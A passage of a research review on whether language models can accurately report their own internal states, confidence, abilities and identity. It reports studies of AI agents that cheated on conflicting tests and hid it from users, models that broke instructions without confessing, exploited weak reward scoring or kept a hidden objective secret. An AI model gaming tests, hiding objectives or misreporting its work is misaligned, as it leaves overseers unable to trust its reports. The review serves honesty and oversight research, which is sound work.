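Qwen3-8B also explained itself better than Llama-3.1-8B did. On the hint questions, some of this advantage may come from self-simulation, since a model can work out what it would have answered without the hint. It could then correctly report that the hint mattered without representing how the hint affected its answer.

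On the feature questions, a closely related model explained another model's features about as well as that model did. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 for describing its own features, while on the same features its close relative Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9, but 74.1 when the researchers first trained a mapping between its activations and Llama-3.1-8B's. Similarity to the target model helps, as it did with Song and colleagues' grammar questions. The explaining model received the feature as an input, so it had to interpret an activation but didn't have to detect one during its own processing.

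Training a model to explain its behaviour also changes the model, but the correct answers used in training still describe the original version. The trained model could therefore end up explaining how it used to behave. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested this by training Qwen3-8B on explanations of its earlier behaviour. They penalised changes in the behaviour itself, but some of it changed anyway. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model gave the one that fitted its new behaviour 79 per cent of the time for hints, 82 per cent for moral judgments about users and 63 per cent for refusals.

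The training labels did not describe the new behaviour, so this is good evidence that the explanations depended on what the model now did. Changes to the activations also tended to move the model's answers and explanations in the same direction (correlation 0.89). Without the penalty, the model's behaviour changed more, its explanations fitted the old behaviour better, and the correlation was only 0.53. A developer who trains a model to explain itself should therefore test the explanations again after any further training.

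### A sense of internal state

Proprioception is the sense that lets people feel where their limbs are without looking, and anyone can check whether they are right by looking. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) proposes an equivalent for models. The state a model reports must exist whether or not the model reports it, and must not be directly visible in the text. A change in the state must also change the report, even if the text stays the same.

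In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. Geiping asks a model, for example, which expert its router ranked highest at layer 17 for the word "cat". With 256 experts, a random guess would be right one time in 256. Unlike questions about arithmetic or feelings, this question has no standard answer in human writing for the model to imitate. Geiping found that models could learn to answer questions about routing and about the probabilities they had given to tokens, without losing other abilities.

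A model trained to report its own internal signals might learn a shortcut. If a router usually sends "cat" to the same expert, the model could memorise the pairing. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* found this problem in models trained to report neuron activations, especially in late layers. Training on examples with directly changed activations reduced this problem and also made reports of natural activations more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. The skill didn't extend to neurons or layers left out of training, so a model that reports one internal signal well may be unable to report a neighbouring one.

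Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, trained small Llama models to say which of ten sentences contained an injected concept. Averaged over many layers and injection strengths, accuracy rose from 9.6 per cent, about chance, to 60.6 per cent in the 1-billion-parameter model, from 14.4 to 34.7 per cent in the 3-billion model, and from 16.8 to 28.3 per cent in the 8-billion model. The two larger models already had perfect accuracy at their best combination of layer and strength before training, so training mainly helped them at less favourable combinations.

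Hahami and colleagues also report that the skill carried over to judging which of two injections was stronger. In the smallest model, training raised average accuracy on this task from 30.2 to at most 52.2 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. At the model's best settings, accuracy rose from 49.9 to 100 per cent, so the skill transferred under some conditions.

### Training models to admit misconduct

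Models often fail to report misconduct even when they recognise it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which AI agents cheated on a task whose test conflicted with its specification. In 97 per cent of them, the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning, but agents disclosed it even partly in only 259 of their reports to users. That count includes reports in which the agent mentioned the unusual code but not that it broke the specification. These agents had the information, so training them to be more willing to share it might be enough.

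OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training of this kind. After answering a user, the model receives a request to list the instructions it should have followed, say whether it followed them and note any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores this confession only for honesty. The score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated.

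OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the probability that the model broke instructions and then failed to confess was 4.4 per cent. If this is a share of all cases, the model must have failed to confess a larger share of its violations. For example, if it broke instructions in 22 per cent of cases, it would have failed to confess one violation in five.

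The method doesn't require developers to know whether the model broke a rule. It relies on the assumption that a true account, backed by evidence, is easier to produce than a false one that would convince the reward model. To test this, OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to score both the answers and the confessions. The trained model learned to exploit the weak scoring of its answers, but its confessions became more accurate. This is encouraging, although a more capable model might produce convincing lies more easily.

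Most of the missed confessions occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake. Confession training is therefore unlikely to reveal an influence that the model never detected.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, used a much simpler form of training. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully said whether its answer had been right. They then gave it long tasks with a hidden objective and told it to keep the objective secret. When asked directly, the trained model almost always admitted that it had a hidden objective, while the original model never did. The trained model falsely claimed to have one in at most 1 per cent of the runs where there was none.

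The trained model also revealed between 28 and 100 per cent of the objective's details, depending on the task, but it was just as likely as before to carry out the objective. Both versions of the model had the objective in their instructions, so the training changed what the model reported about it. The experiment doesn't show that the same training would reveal a goal that a model had learned during training without ever seeing it in writing.

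### Admissions and explanations

Suppose a model admits that it wrote code that passes a test without solving the problem, and says it did so because it thought the user was in a hurry. An assessor can check the admission against the code and the instructions. The stated reason is a claim about what caused the behaviour, and a reward model given only the transcript can score only how plausible that claim sounds. Training could therefore make a model's admissions reliable while its explanations remained confabulated.

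In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the model labelled its sentences with false word counts. In its confession, it admitted that the counts were wrong. It could have discovered this by recounting the words, as any reader could, so the confession isn't evidence of introspection. Such a confession is still useful to an overseer who doesn't have time to count.

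Many safety decisions require a description of what the model will do in other situations, which is more than an admission but less than a full account of the mechanism. *Self-CTRL* (2026) evaluates a model's explanation by how well an outsider can use it to predict the model's behaviour. For example, a model's explanation might be that it refuses a request if and only if the word "bomb" appears. This is a poor policy, but if the description is accurate, an overseer can predict wrong refusals without knowing how the model detects the word or why it learned the rule. However, the test covers only the situations that somebody thinks to try.

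Other researchers train models to describe behaviour learned in training that is not written in their instructions. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) starts with many copies of a model, each trained to show a known behaviour, such as answering mathematics questions correctly only when given a password. The researchers then train a single adapter that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. Auditors can apply this adapter to a model whose behaviour they don't know.

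Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested this method on seven hidden behaviours. The method missed some entirely and consistently described wrong behaviours instead. Their own adapter, built using the dataset that taught the model its behaviour, detected all seven and roughly halved the rate of false descriptions. It succeeded even when the model had become misaligned in ways that weren't predictable from the dataset alone, so it seems to have used information from the model itself. The remaining false descriptions could still lead auditors to spend time investigating behaviours the model doesn't have.

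## How sure models say they are and how able they think they are

A model's stated confidence is one of the easiest self-reports to check. If a model gives 90 per cent confidence for each of a hundred answers, researchers can count how many are right without knowing how the model works.

### Three measures of confidence

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the reasoning model Qwen3-14B was asked to name the first British city to be a European City of Culture, in 1990. The model answered York, when the correct answer is Glasgow, and gave its confidence as 85 per cent. A probe that read the model's activations just before the answer estimated about a 66 per cent chance that York was right.

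A probe of this kind is usually a short formula. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this version:

chance that the answer is right = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−(*w*·*h* + *b*)</sup>)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* gives each activation a weight, and *b* shifts the result up or down. Researchers fit *w* and *b* to answers they have already marked as right or wrong.

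A third measure, besides the stated number and the probe's reading, is the probability the model gave to the words of its answer as it wrote them. This token probability exists whether or not anyone asks about confidence. It is easiest to interpret when the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. Free answers are harder to interpret because the same answer can be worded in several ways, such as "Glasgow" and "the city of Glasgow", and the probability is split among them.

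*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities but poorly calibrated statements of confidence, or the reverse.

### Calibration and ranking

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. To measure this, researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, such as 80 to 90 per cent, and compare the two figures in each group:

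calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group) × |average confidence − share correct|

If a model's stated confidence is 90 per cent on each of 100 answers and 70 are right, its calibration error is 20 percentage points. Suppose its stated confidence is 60 per cent on each of another 100 answers and 80 are right. Its average confidence and overall accuracy are now both 75 per cent, but its calibration error is still 20 points, because overconfidence in one group doesn't cancel underconfidence in the other.

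Calibration is separate from the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones, which AUROC measures. A model that gives 70 per cent confidence for every answer and gets 70 per cent right is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so a reviewer can't use its confidence to decide which answers to check. A model that gives 99 per cent for every right answer and 98 per cent for every wrong one has an AUROC of 1, but it may be badly overconfident.

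In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions (described in Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, 2026). Later studies comparing token probabilities with stated confidence reached conflicting conclusions. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one that favoured stated confidence and another that favoured token probabilities for less common questions. It also shows that the choice of measure can change which signal looks better, even for the same answers.

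### Stated confidence compared with a probe

Xi and colleagues compared stated confidence with a probe on four sets of factual questions, using 1,000 questions from each set and ten answers per question. They fitted the probe only on TriviaQA training questions, which were not used in the comparison. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B.

| Question set | Correct answers | Calibration error of stated confidence | Calibration error of probe |
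|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 17.8 points | 1.5 points |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 52.9 points | 1.4 points |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 43.6 points | 7.8 points |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 6.6% | 66.1 points | 7.5 points |

The model was overconfident on all four sets. Its accuracy fell by 66 points from TriviaQA to SimpleQA-Verified, but its average stated confidence fell by only about 20. An operator therefore can't correct the stated confidence by subtracting a fixed amount. Subtracting 18 points would work well on TriviaQA but would leave an error of nearly 50 points on SimpleQA-Verified.

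We would expect the probe to have low error on TriviaQA because it was fitted to TriviaQA answers, whereas the model never had that kind of feedback on its stated numbers. The other three sets are a fairer comparison, and the probe's large advantage there suggests that the activations contain information about accuracy that the stated number leaves out. On a set of mathematics problems, however, the probe's percentages were no longer calibrated, though it still tended to rank right answers above wrong ones.

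The stated number still ranked answers well on EntityQuestions, with an AUROC of 0.81 compared with 0.91 for the probe, even though it was wrong by 53 points on average. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found an even clearer difference between ranking and calibration in a model that forecasts events. The model's stated probabilities ranked forecasts as well as the probe did (AUROC 0.758 and 0.756), so they contained as much information about which forecasts were right, but their calibration error was 9.3 points, compared with 4.4 for the probe.

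A probe is also a poor measure of whether an individual answer is right. When Qwen3-14B gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC for telling them apart was only 0.65. The probe mostly detects whether the model tends to do well on a question, which may be why it gave York as much as 66 per cent.

Training probably accounts for much of the overconfidence. Reasoning models learn from rewards for correct answers. The reward is the same for a lucky guess as for an answer the model has good reason to give, and it doesn't depend on whether the stated confidence is accurate. Xi and colleagues showed that different training helps. They replaced the stated numbers in the model's reasoning with the probe's scores, so that "York, 85" became "York, 66", and trained a base model from the same family on the edited texts. The new model's average calibration error was 11.3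 points on the three question sets it hadn't trained on, compared with 54.2 for the original model.

### Where the stated number forms

Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind traced how Gemma 3 27B produces a confidence rating. They gave the model a trivia question, its own earlier answer and then a request to rate its confidence in that answer. The model might have evaluated the answer only when it reached the request, or as soon as the answer ended, storing the result to retrieve later.

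The researchers took the activations at the line break just after an answer the model was unsure of and inserted them at the same place after an answer it was sure of. The model's confidence rating fell, although the text had not changed. The opposite swap raised the rating. Swaps between two answers with similar ratings had no consistent effect. A transformer can't attend to later text, so the activations at the line break must have formed before the model reached the request for a rating.

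The researchers then blocked attention between particular positions to see how the information travelled. In the middle layers, it moved from the answer to the line break, and several layers later it moved from the line break to the position where the model writes its rating. Blocking either step changed the rating in about 20 per cent of trials. Blocking direct attention from the last position to the question and answer changed it in about 10 per cent, no more than a control did. Each of these interventions left most ratings unchanged, so the information probably has other routes as well.

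Stated confidence therefore meets Lindsey's criteria better than Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of addition does. Even when it is inaccurate, it depends on an internal state through a route inside the model. But it may not involve much self-knowledge. Kumaran and colleagues pasted the model's earlier answer into the prompt, and they point out that a transformer computes exactly the same activations for pasted text as for text it has just written. Gemma would therefore give the same rating if somebody else had written the answer and the text were identical. The model uses what it knows about the subject to rate the answer, but it doesn't assess how it found that answer.

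Gemma's ratings reflect more than token probabilities. Six measures based on these probabilities together explained 10 per cent of the variation in the ratings, while the activations at the line break explained 38 per cent. Even with this extra information, the ratings predicted accuracy less well than the average token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

Xi and colleagues cite another study by Kumaran, which found that a model's stated confidence predicted whether it would submit or withhold an answer much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. On this view, a rating of "90 per cent" is closer to a sign that the model will submit its answer than to an estimate of the odds that the answer is right.

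Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, reach a similar conclusion from the geometry of activations in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fitted one probe to the models' accuracy and another to their stated confidence. The probes' directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction. Miao and Ungar infer that the models represent their likelihood of being right separately from the confidence they will state. The two could still be correlated, because activations along perpendicular directions can rise and fall together.

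The way a tester asks for a confidence rating may also matter. When a model only rated its confidence, without solving the problem, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned (up to +0.26). When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, they were opposed, sometimes strongly (as low as −0.63). Testers might therefore do better to ask for the rating separately, though this result comes from small models.

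### Why stated values cluster near the top

Miao and Ungar write that models' stated confidence clusters near the top of the scale regardless of accuracy, and cite earlier work that found post-training makes this worse. Their own figures are consistent with this. Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence was between 19 and 52 per cent for the base version, depending on the questions and the setup, and 88 per cent for the post-trained version. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 59 to 67 per cent before post-training and 88 per cent after. These gaps are large, though the conditions may not have matched exactly.

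People tend to give their confidence in round numbers, and a model that learned from their writing might well do the same. This would explain little of Qwen3-14B's error of 66 points on SimpleQA-Verified, because rounding to the nearest ten changes a number by at most five points.

It matters more whether the high confidence values compress a richer internal signal or are just a habit of speech. If they compress it, the signal varies widely but the model reports most of it as numbers between, say, 85 and 95. The model may instead output "90 per cent" out of habit, because assistants usually sound sure, in which case the number has little to do with the signal.

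Some of Miao and Ungar's results look like compression. They pushed the activations of the post-trained Llama model towards low confidence, using a vector taken from the base model:

| Strength of the push | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|
| None | 87.8% |
| 0.25 | 85.8% |
| 0.50 | 39.2% |
| 0.75 | 11.4% |

The smallest push had almost no effect, but the next one more than halved the stated confidence. We would expect this if a wide range of internal values produced nearly the same high number. The base model's confidence fell more evenly. But an artificial push may not act like a natural change in confidence, and the results don't show how much the signal varies from one ordinary question to the next.

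The ranking results suggest that both explanations are partly right. If stated confidence were only a habit, its AUROC would be about 0.5, but Qwen3-14B's was 0.81 on EntityQuestions. However, when Xi and colleagues tested another model, Ministral-3-8B, on SimpleQA-Verified, the AUROC was just 0.53, so a habit would explain its stated confidence on those questions almost as well.

A more direct test would use the probability the model gives to each number it could state. A model might say "90" for two answers, having given 60 per cent probability to "90" and 40 per cent to "70" for the first, but 99 per cent to "90" for the second. If the probability-weighted average ranked answers much better than the stated number, the information would have reached the last layer and been lost only when the model chose a single number.

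### Guessing and claiming to know

A model that can't answer a question correctly may guess or decline to answer. Its guessing rate is the share of such questions on which it guesses:

guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions the model did not answer correctly

A model can have a high guessing rate and still give few wrong answers. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on six of the other ten. Another answers 40 correctly and guesses wrongly on six of the other 60. Both give six wrong answers, but their guessing rates are 60 and 10 per cent.

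Guessing, which is answering without knowing, also differs from false confidence, which is overstating how likely an answer is to be right. A model that says "I don't know, but my best guess is York" is guessing without false confidence. A model that declines every question it finds hard can still be falsely confident if it claims to be 99 per cent sure of its other answers and gets a fifth of them wrong. How often a model guesses may mainly reflect what training rewarded. If training gives no reward for declining and no penalty for a wrong answer, a model does better by guessing even when it has an accurate sense of what it knows.

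In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) let models mark their answers as guesses. They used 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as the inflation rate in June 2023 or a month-end share price. Models first had to choose the right value from a short list. In a separate question, each value appeared twice, once with the statement "I know this value" and once as the best guess of a model that doesn't know it.

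| Model | Correct answers | Claims to know | Correct when it claims to know | Correct when it says it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

Random guessing would get about 27 per cent correct. The first column excludes figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value.

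Qian and colleagues conclude that most of the leading models they tested know more than they claim to. For GPT-5, a strict standard for "I know" would explain much of the gap. It was right 95 per cent of the time when it claimed to know, and someone who is 61 per cent sure of a figure can honestly say they don't know it. Recognising a share price among four options is also easier than recalling it, and the gap was widest for share prices, where GPT-5 was right 59 per cent of the time but claimed to know only 5 per cent. Neither explanation fits the two small Qwen models, which claimed to know about 70 per cent of the facts but did little better than chance.

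The claims also changed with the wording of the question. When Qian and colleagues asked GPT-5 to predict a past value, it claimed to know the outcome already in 39 per cent of cases. When they told it to answer as if the date were just before the outcome, that share fell to 1 per cent, but its accuracy only fell from 76 to 75 per cent. GPT-5 was arguably just following instructions, but anyone who took its denials as evidence that it was making real forecasts would be misled.

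### Decisions that reveal confidence

One way to avoid these wording problems is to observe behavior instead of asking for a description. Animal researchers let their subjects skip difficult trials and check whether they skip the ones they would have failed. In *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, Christopher Ackerman adapts this idea for language models in two games.

In the Delegate Game, a model can answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate, and it tries to get as many right answers for the team as possible. It has already seen how often the teammate is right. Because the model answered all the questions in an earlier test, the experimenter can check whether it keeps the ones it got right and passes the ones it got wrong to the teammate.

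Eight of 11 models from 2025 and earlier improved their accuracy this way on hard multiple-choice science questions, but only two did so on short factual questions. Some models failed because of their threshold for delegating, not because they lacked information; Grok-3, for example, delegated too often. The correlation between a model's choices and its earlier results is less sensitive to such thresholds, and it showed some ability in most models on every set of questions. The highest correlation was 0.32. For a model that got half the questions right and delegated half, that would mean making the right choice 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

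Even this may overstate what the models know about themselves. Long questions tend to be hard for everyone, so a model could delegate them without any sense of its own confidence. In several models, choices were still linked to earlier results after the analysis accounted for some cues like length. But Singh and colleagues hold that a test of introspection should not be solvable from the input at all. A stricter test would have a second model predict which questions the first will get wrong, and check whether the first model's own choices predict its errors more accurately.

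The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can work out what it would have said. The experimenter shows the model a question from the earlier test, says its answer was wrong, and asks for a different one. The model can't see its earlier answer, so it has to work out what that answer was in order to avoid it. In the control, the experimenter says the answer was lost and asks the model to choose again. Several models changed their answers more often in the game than in the control, and newer and larger ones generally did best.

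A model could also change more answers by choosing more randomly. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok-3 spread their probability over more options in the game, which fits that explanation, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 spread theirs over fewer. When these four models changed an answer, they switched to their second choice from the earlier test in 44 to 73 per cent of cases. The first account of the game suggested that all but one of the models might be using some other strategy. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) is more positive. It finds the performance of several models hard to explain without some ability to model themselves, but it calls the abilities in both games limited and dependent on context.

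### What models know about their identity and abilities

A model may have some sense of whether it can answer a particular question but still be wrong about what it can do in general. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked recent Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without a system prompt (the instructions an application normally adds before the user's first message). They named the right family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but could not identify their tier or version, such as Opus 5 or Opus 5.5. Chat applications supply this information in the system prompt, so a correct answer there shows only that the model can use the information in its prompt.

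Variengien also asked models to estimate their own score on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Recent models underestimated their scores. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates, although Haiku is a smaller type of model and Fable 5.2 is one of the two models at the top of the index, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*.

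The models could then search the web and run code to test themselves, but they barely changed their estimates. Most of the changes came from models working out when their training data ended and assuming they were a model released after that date. Variengien describes these as quick experimental results, so the details may not hold up in a larger study.

Some models even get their model family wrong. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a post from March 2026, gives examples of Kimi K2.5 calling itself Claude and a DeepSeek model calling itself ChatGPT. When asked in Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified itself as ChatGPT in one reply and named DeepSeek as its developer in another. If these answers came from a stable representation of the model's identity, they shouldn't depend on the language of the question.

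### Self-models learned from text about earlier models

Variengien suggests that models may base their picture of themselves mainly on training data about earlier models rather than on their own behaviour. Those earlier models were weaker, so a new model that relied on this data would underestimate itself. Training on millions of difficult tasks might not correct the error, because it rewards the model for solving the tasks, not for remembering that it can solve them.

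The mistakes about names fit this idea. *Some models don't identify with their official name* points out that early assistants tended to call themselves ChatGPT because they had little other evidence of what an AI assistant was. It adds that developers who train a model on another model's outputs may pass on that model's identity too. Reputation also seems to influence how models attribute authorship. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models asked which system wrote a text often credited high-quality writing to GPT or Claude.

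Qian and colleagues' results may show a similar effect in Llama-3.3-70B. Its accuracy fell to chance on economic facts dated after mid-2021, but it still claimed to know those dated up to early 2023, closer to its official cutoff of December 2023. It seems to have based its claims on what it believed it should know rather than on what it could recall.

Low estimates on the index could have simpler causes. A model whose training ended before the latest scores came out may not know how high scores now go, so it could give too low a number even with an accurate idea of what it can do. Developers may also train assistants to be modest. The models also failed to update after testing themselves, but they had the results in front of them as text, so this isn't a failure of introspection. They may have chosen tests that were too easy to be informative, or been unable to convert the results into a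 score on the index.

Text about earlier models also can't explain every error. If all models' claims about themselves came from similar text, we would expect weak and strong models to make similar claims. But on the economic facts, the weakest models claimed to know the most. Claims about individual facts may depend more on how each developer trained its model to express doubt than on any general idea of what AI systems can do.

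Researchers could ask a model to predict whether it can do specific tasks, such as fixing a particular software bug, and whether a named older system could do them. Similar predictions would suggest that the model uses its knowledge of earlier systems to describe itself. Researchers could then train one copy of a model on invented articles that describe AI assistants as very capable, and another copy on articles that describe them as weak. If the copies performed equally well but gave different estimates of their own abilities, the articles would have caused the difference.

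## Whether the errors in self-reports follow the pattern of a simplified self-model

Wrong self-reports have at least four possible explanations. A model might be describing a compact self-model that it uses for control and that leaves out how its processing works, as attention schema theory proposes for people. It might be repeating a description learned from human writing or from training about AI, as models seem to do when they misjudge their own abilities. The connection between an internal state and the model's words might be missing or blocked. Or the model might accurately access only a few of its states and guess about the rest.

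### What each explanation predicts

In attention schema theory, the schema is used both to control attention and to produce reports, and *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) treats these as separate steps in the argument. If a language model had a self-model like this, its reports should leave out the same things however a tester words the question, because they would all draw on one source. The reports should change when something the self-model tracks changes, but not when only an omitted detail does. Damage to the self-model should make both control and reports worse. The tester has to specify in advance what the self-model tracks, or the explanation could fit any result.

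A borrowed description should stay the same as long as the questions prompt the same familiar account, but it may change with the language of the question or the character the model plays. It shouldn't change when the mechanism changes. The model doesn't use the description to perform the task, so removing the description shouldn't worsen its performance. Other systems should also be able to describe the model about as accurately as it describes itself.

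If the route from internal information to reports is missing, rewording the question shouldn't help, though training might. If the route is blocked, a different prompt may help a lot. In both cases, a probe should find information that the reports lack, and damage to the route should impair reports but not control.

If a model has narrow access to its own states, its reports should be accurate for some states and wrong for neighbouring ones. Damage to the mechanism that provides this access should impair reports about the states it covers. It should impair control only if the model also uses the mechanism for control, in which case the mechanism is itself a small self-model.

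### Internal signals that affect both behaviour and reports

The prediction about damage best distinguishes a compact self-model from other explanations. Three sets of experiments, on confidence, familiarity and authorship, come close to testing it.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with an extra option to decline. They described the decision with a formula:

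chance of declining = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−(*a* + *b* × confidence + *c* × difficulty)</sup>)

Here *b* is negative, so a model declines less often as its confidence rises. Confidence, measured from token probabilities before the model had the option to decline, had an effect about ten times as large as those of the alternatives the researchers considered. Stated confidence also helped predict which questions a model would decline, though it predicted accuracy less well.

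When the researchers pushed Gemma 3 27B's activations towards high confidence, it declined to answer less often, and when they pushed towards low confidence, it declined more often. But they derived the push by comparing questions where Gemma strongly preferred its best answer over declining and questions where that preference was weak. The push might therefore just make answering more likely, without changing any estimate of whether the answer is right. Earlier work showed that swapping activations changes Gemma's stated confidence, but those swaps were at a different point in the text, so the two experiments may not have changed the same signal.

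*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found features in small Gemma and Llama models that are active when the model reads a name it can give facts about, and others that are active for unfamiliar names. Strengthening an "unknown" feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question about unfamiliar names, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening a "known" feature could make it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The features also changed how much later attention heads attended to the name. When the researchers asked the model whether it was sure it knew a person or thing, strengthening a "known" feature shifted its answer slightly toward yes, and strengthening an "unknown" feature shifted it slightly toward no.

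These features therefore influence attention, behaviour and reports, which is much of what attention schema theory requires. But they represent whether a name is familiar, not where the model is attending. They can influence attention without representing it, just as a thermostat can switch on a boiler without representing the boiler.

The clearest result comes from *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which placed the same text in a conversation as the model's own message, a user's message or a system message. In 13 of 25 open models, the activations distinguished the model's own message from the other two. Seven of those 13 could also identify their own messages, and none of the other 12 could.

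The researchers then edited the mark in six of the models. At each layer, they replaced eight coordinates of the model's own message with the values from the same text presented as a user's message. The models then claimed the message as theirs at most 7 per cent of the time. The opposite edit made them more likely to claim a user's message. The edits also changed the role the models took in a guessing game, when they could play it properly. The correct move in the game depended on who had written a message, but nobody asked about authorship. The models still correctly answered at least 93 per cent of questions about arithmetic and the message's contents.

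This is good evidence that the model uses the same representation for both report and behaviour. The representation is also very simple. The conversation's formatting already labels each message, and the model treats a message with its label as its own even if someone else wrote the text, so the representation records the label and not how the model produced the words.

### The cases compared

In the table, "unknown" means that the experiments don't settle the question.

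| What the model reports | Same across wordings? | Follows the mechanism? | Damage affects control and report? | Explanations that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How it added 36 and 59 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Borrowed description, missing route |
| Why it gave an answer that a hint suggested | Partly: asking about sources did not reliably help | Often not | Unknown | Missing or blocked route, borrowed description |
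| That it detects an injected concept | No | Yes, in some models | Report affected, control unknown | Narrow access, blocked route |
| Which concept it detects | Unknown | Seldom | Unknown | Borrowed description (a typical word) |
| Whether one of its components changed | Yes: near chance for four kinds of question | No | Unknown | Missing or blocked route |
| How it weighs options, after training | Unknown | Yes, in some models | Choices and reports share parts | Narrow access, compact self-model |
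| How confident it is | Partly | Partly | Probably, from separate experiments | Compact self-model, narrow access |
| Whether it knows a name | Unknown | Slightly | Yes, but report only slightly | Compact self-model |
| Whether it wrote a message | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Compact self-model, narrow access |
| Which model it is and how able | No | No: stronger and weaker models gave similar estimates | Unknown | Borrowed description |

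Errors in self-reports don't all follow the same pattern. The best evidence for simplified self-models comes from reports about confidence, familiarity and authorship, each of which can depend on one simple signal. Reports about methods and reasons would require a model to represent several steps of its own processing, and the errors in these reports don't follow the pattern of a simplified self-model.

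Two explanations together fit Claude 3.5 Haiku's error about how it adds numbers. It may have left out its two pathways because information about them had no route to its report, and it may have described carrying the 1 instead because it borrowed that description from human explanations of addition. A compact self-model could also explain the error.

Errors in self-reports about hints are hard to classify even with access to the activations. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, told models that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. In three models, this raised the rate of that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested mentioned the expert in at most 1.8 per cent of cases, and the fourth in 6.4 per cent. A model might use the expert's opinion when writing its explanation but not mention it, or it might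 work out a justification from the answer alone.

Eftekharizadeh looked for evidence that the models used the hint. In the most promising result, changing the activations along a direction that tracked the expert's choice had a clear effect on the explanation. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of that effect, so such evidence can easily mislead. One model passed the test on one measure, though the edits being compared differed in size. Eftekharizadeh therefore treats the use of the hint as not established, but doesn't rule it out.

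Descriptions borrowed from human writing can't fully account for models' explanations of their answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its answers help an observer predict its behaviour more than explanations of the same answers by models from other families, including stronger ones. If explanations came only from shared human writing, the stronger models should have done at least as well. But the comparison doesn't rule out that a nearly identical model could explain the answers equally well, as happened with judgments of grammar.

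Unstable answers are weaker evidence against a self-model than they appear. A Llama model that Zou and colleagues tested located 72 per cent of injected concepts when the ten positions were labelled with digits in order, but only 27 per cent when they were labelled with number words in random order. With digits in random order, it reported an injection in 87 per cent of trials that had none. The labels can't have changed what the injection did to the activations, so much of the instability must arise between the internal signal and the answer. If that step is so fragile, a stable self-model could also produce unstable answers. That fragility less easily explains why a model would call itself Claude in one language and ChatGPT in another.

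Overconfidence is the error in the table that most resembles the error of a simplified self-model. The error is usually in the same direction, and the model's stated confidence still depends on an internal signal that seems related to one it uses to decide whether to answer. But Gemma's confidence rating seems to reflect what it knows about the subject rather than how it found the answer. Narrow access to that knowledge, combined with a learned habit of sounding sure, would fit these findings about as well as a simplified self-model.

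### Whether language models have an attention schema

None of the signals in the table represents attention. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that language models arguably have the attention that Graziano's theory requires, but that the theory also requires a descriptive model of that attention. Farrell and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how closely attention in transformers resembles human attention, so even the claim that language models have the required attention is open to dispute.

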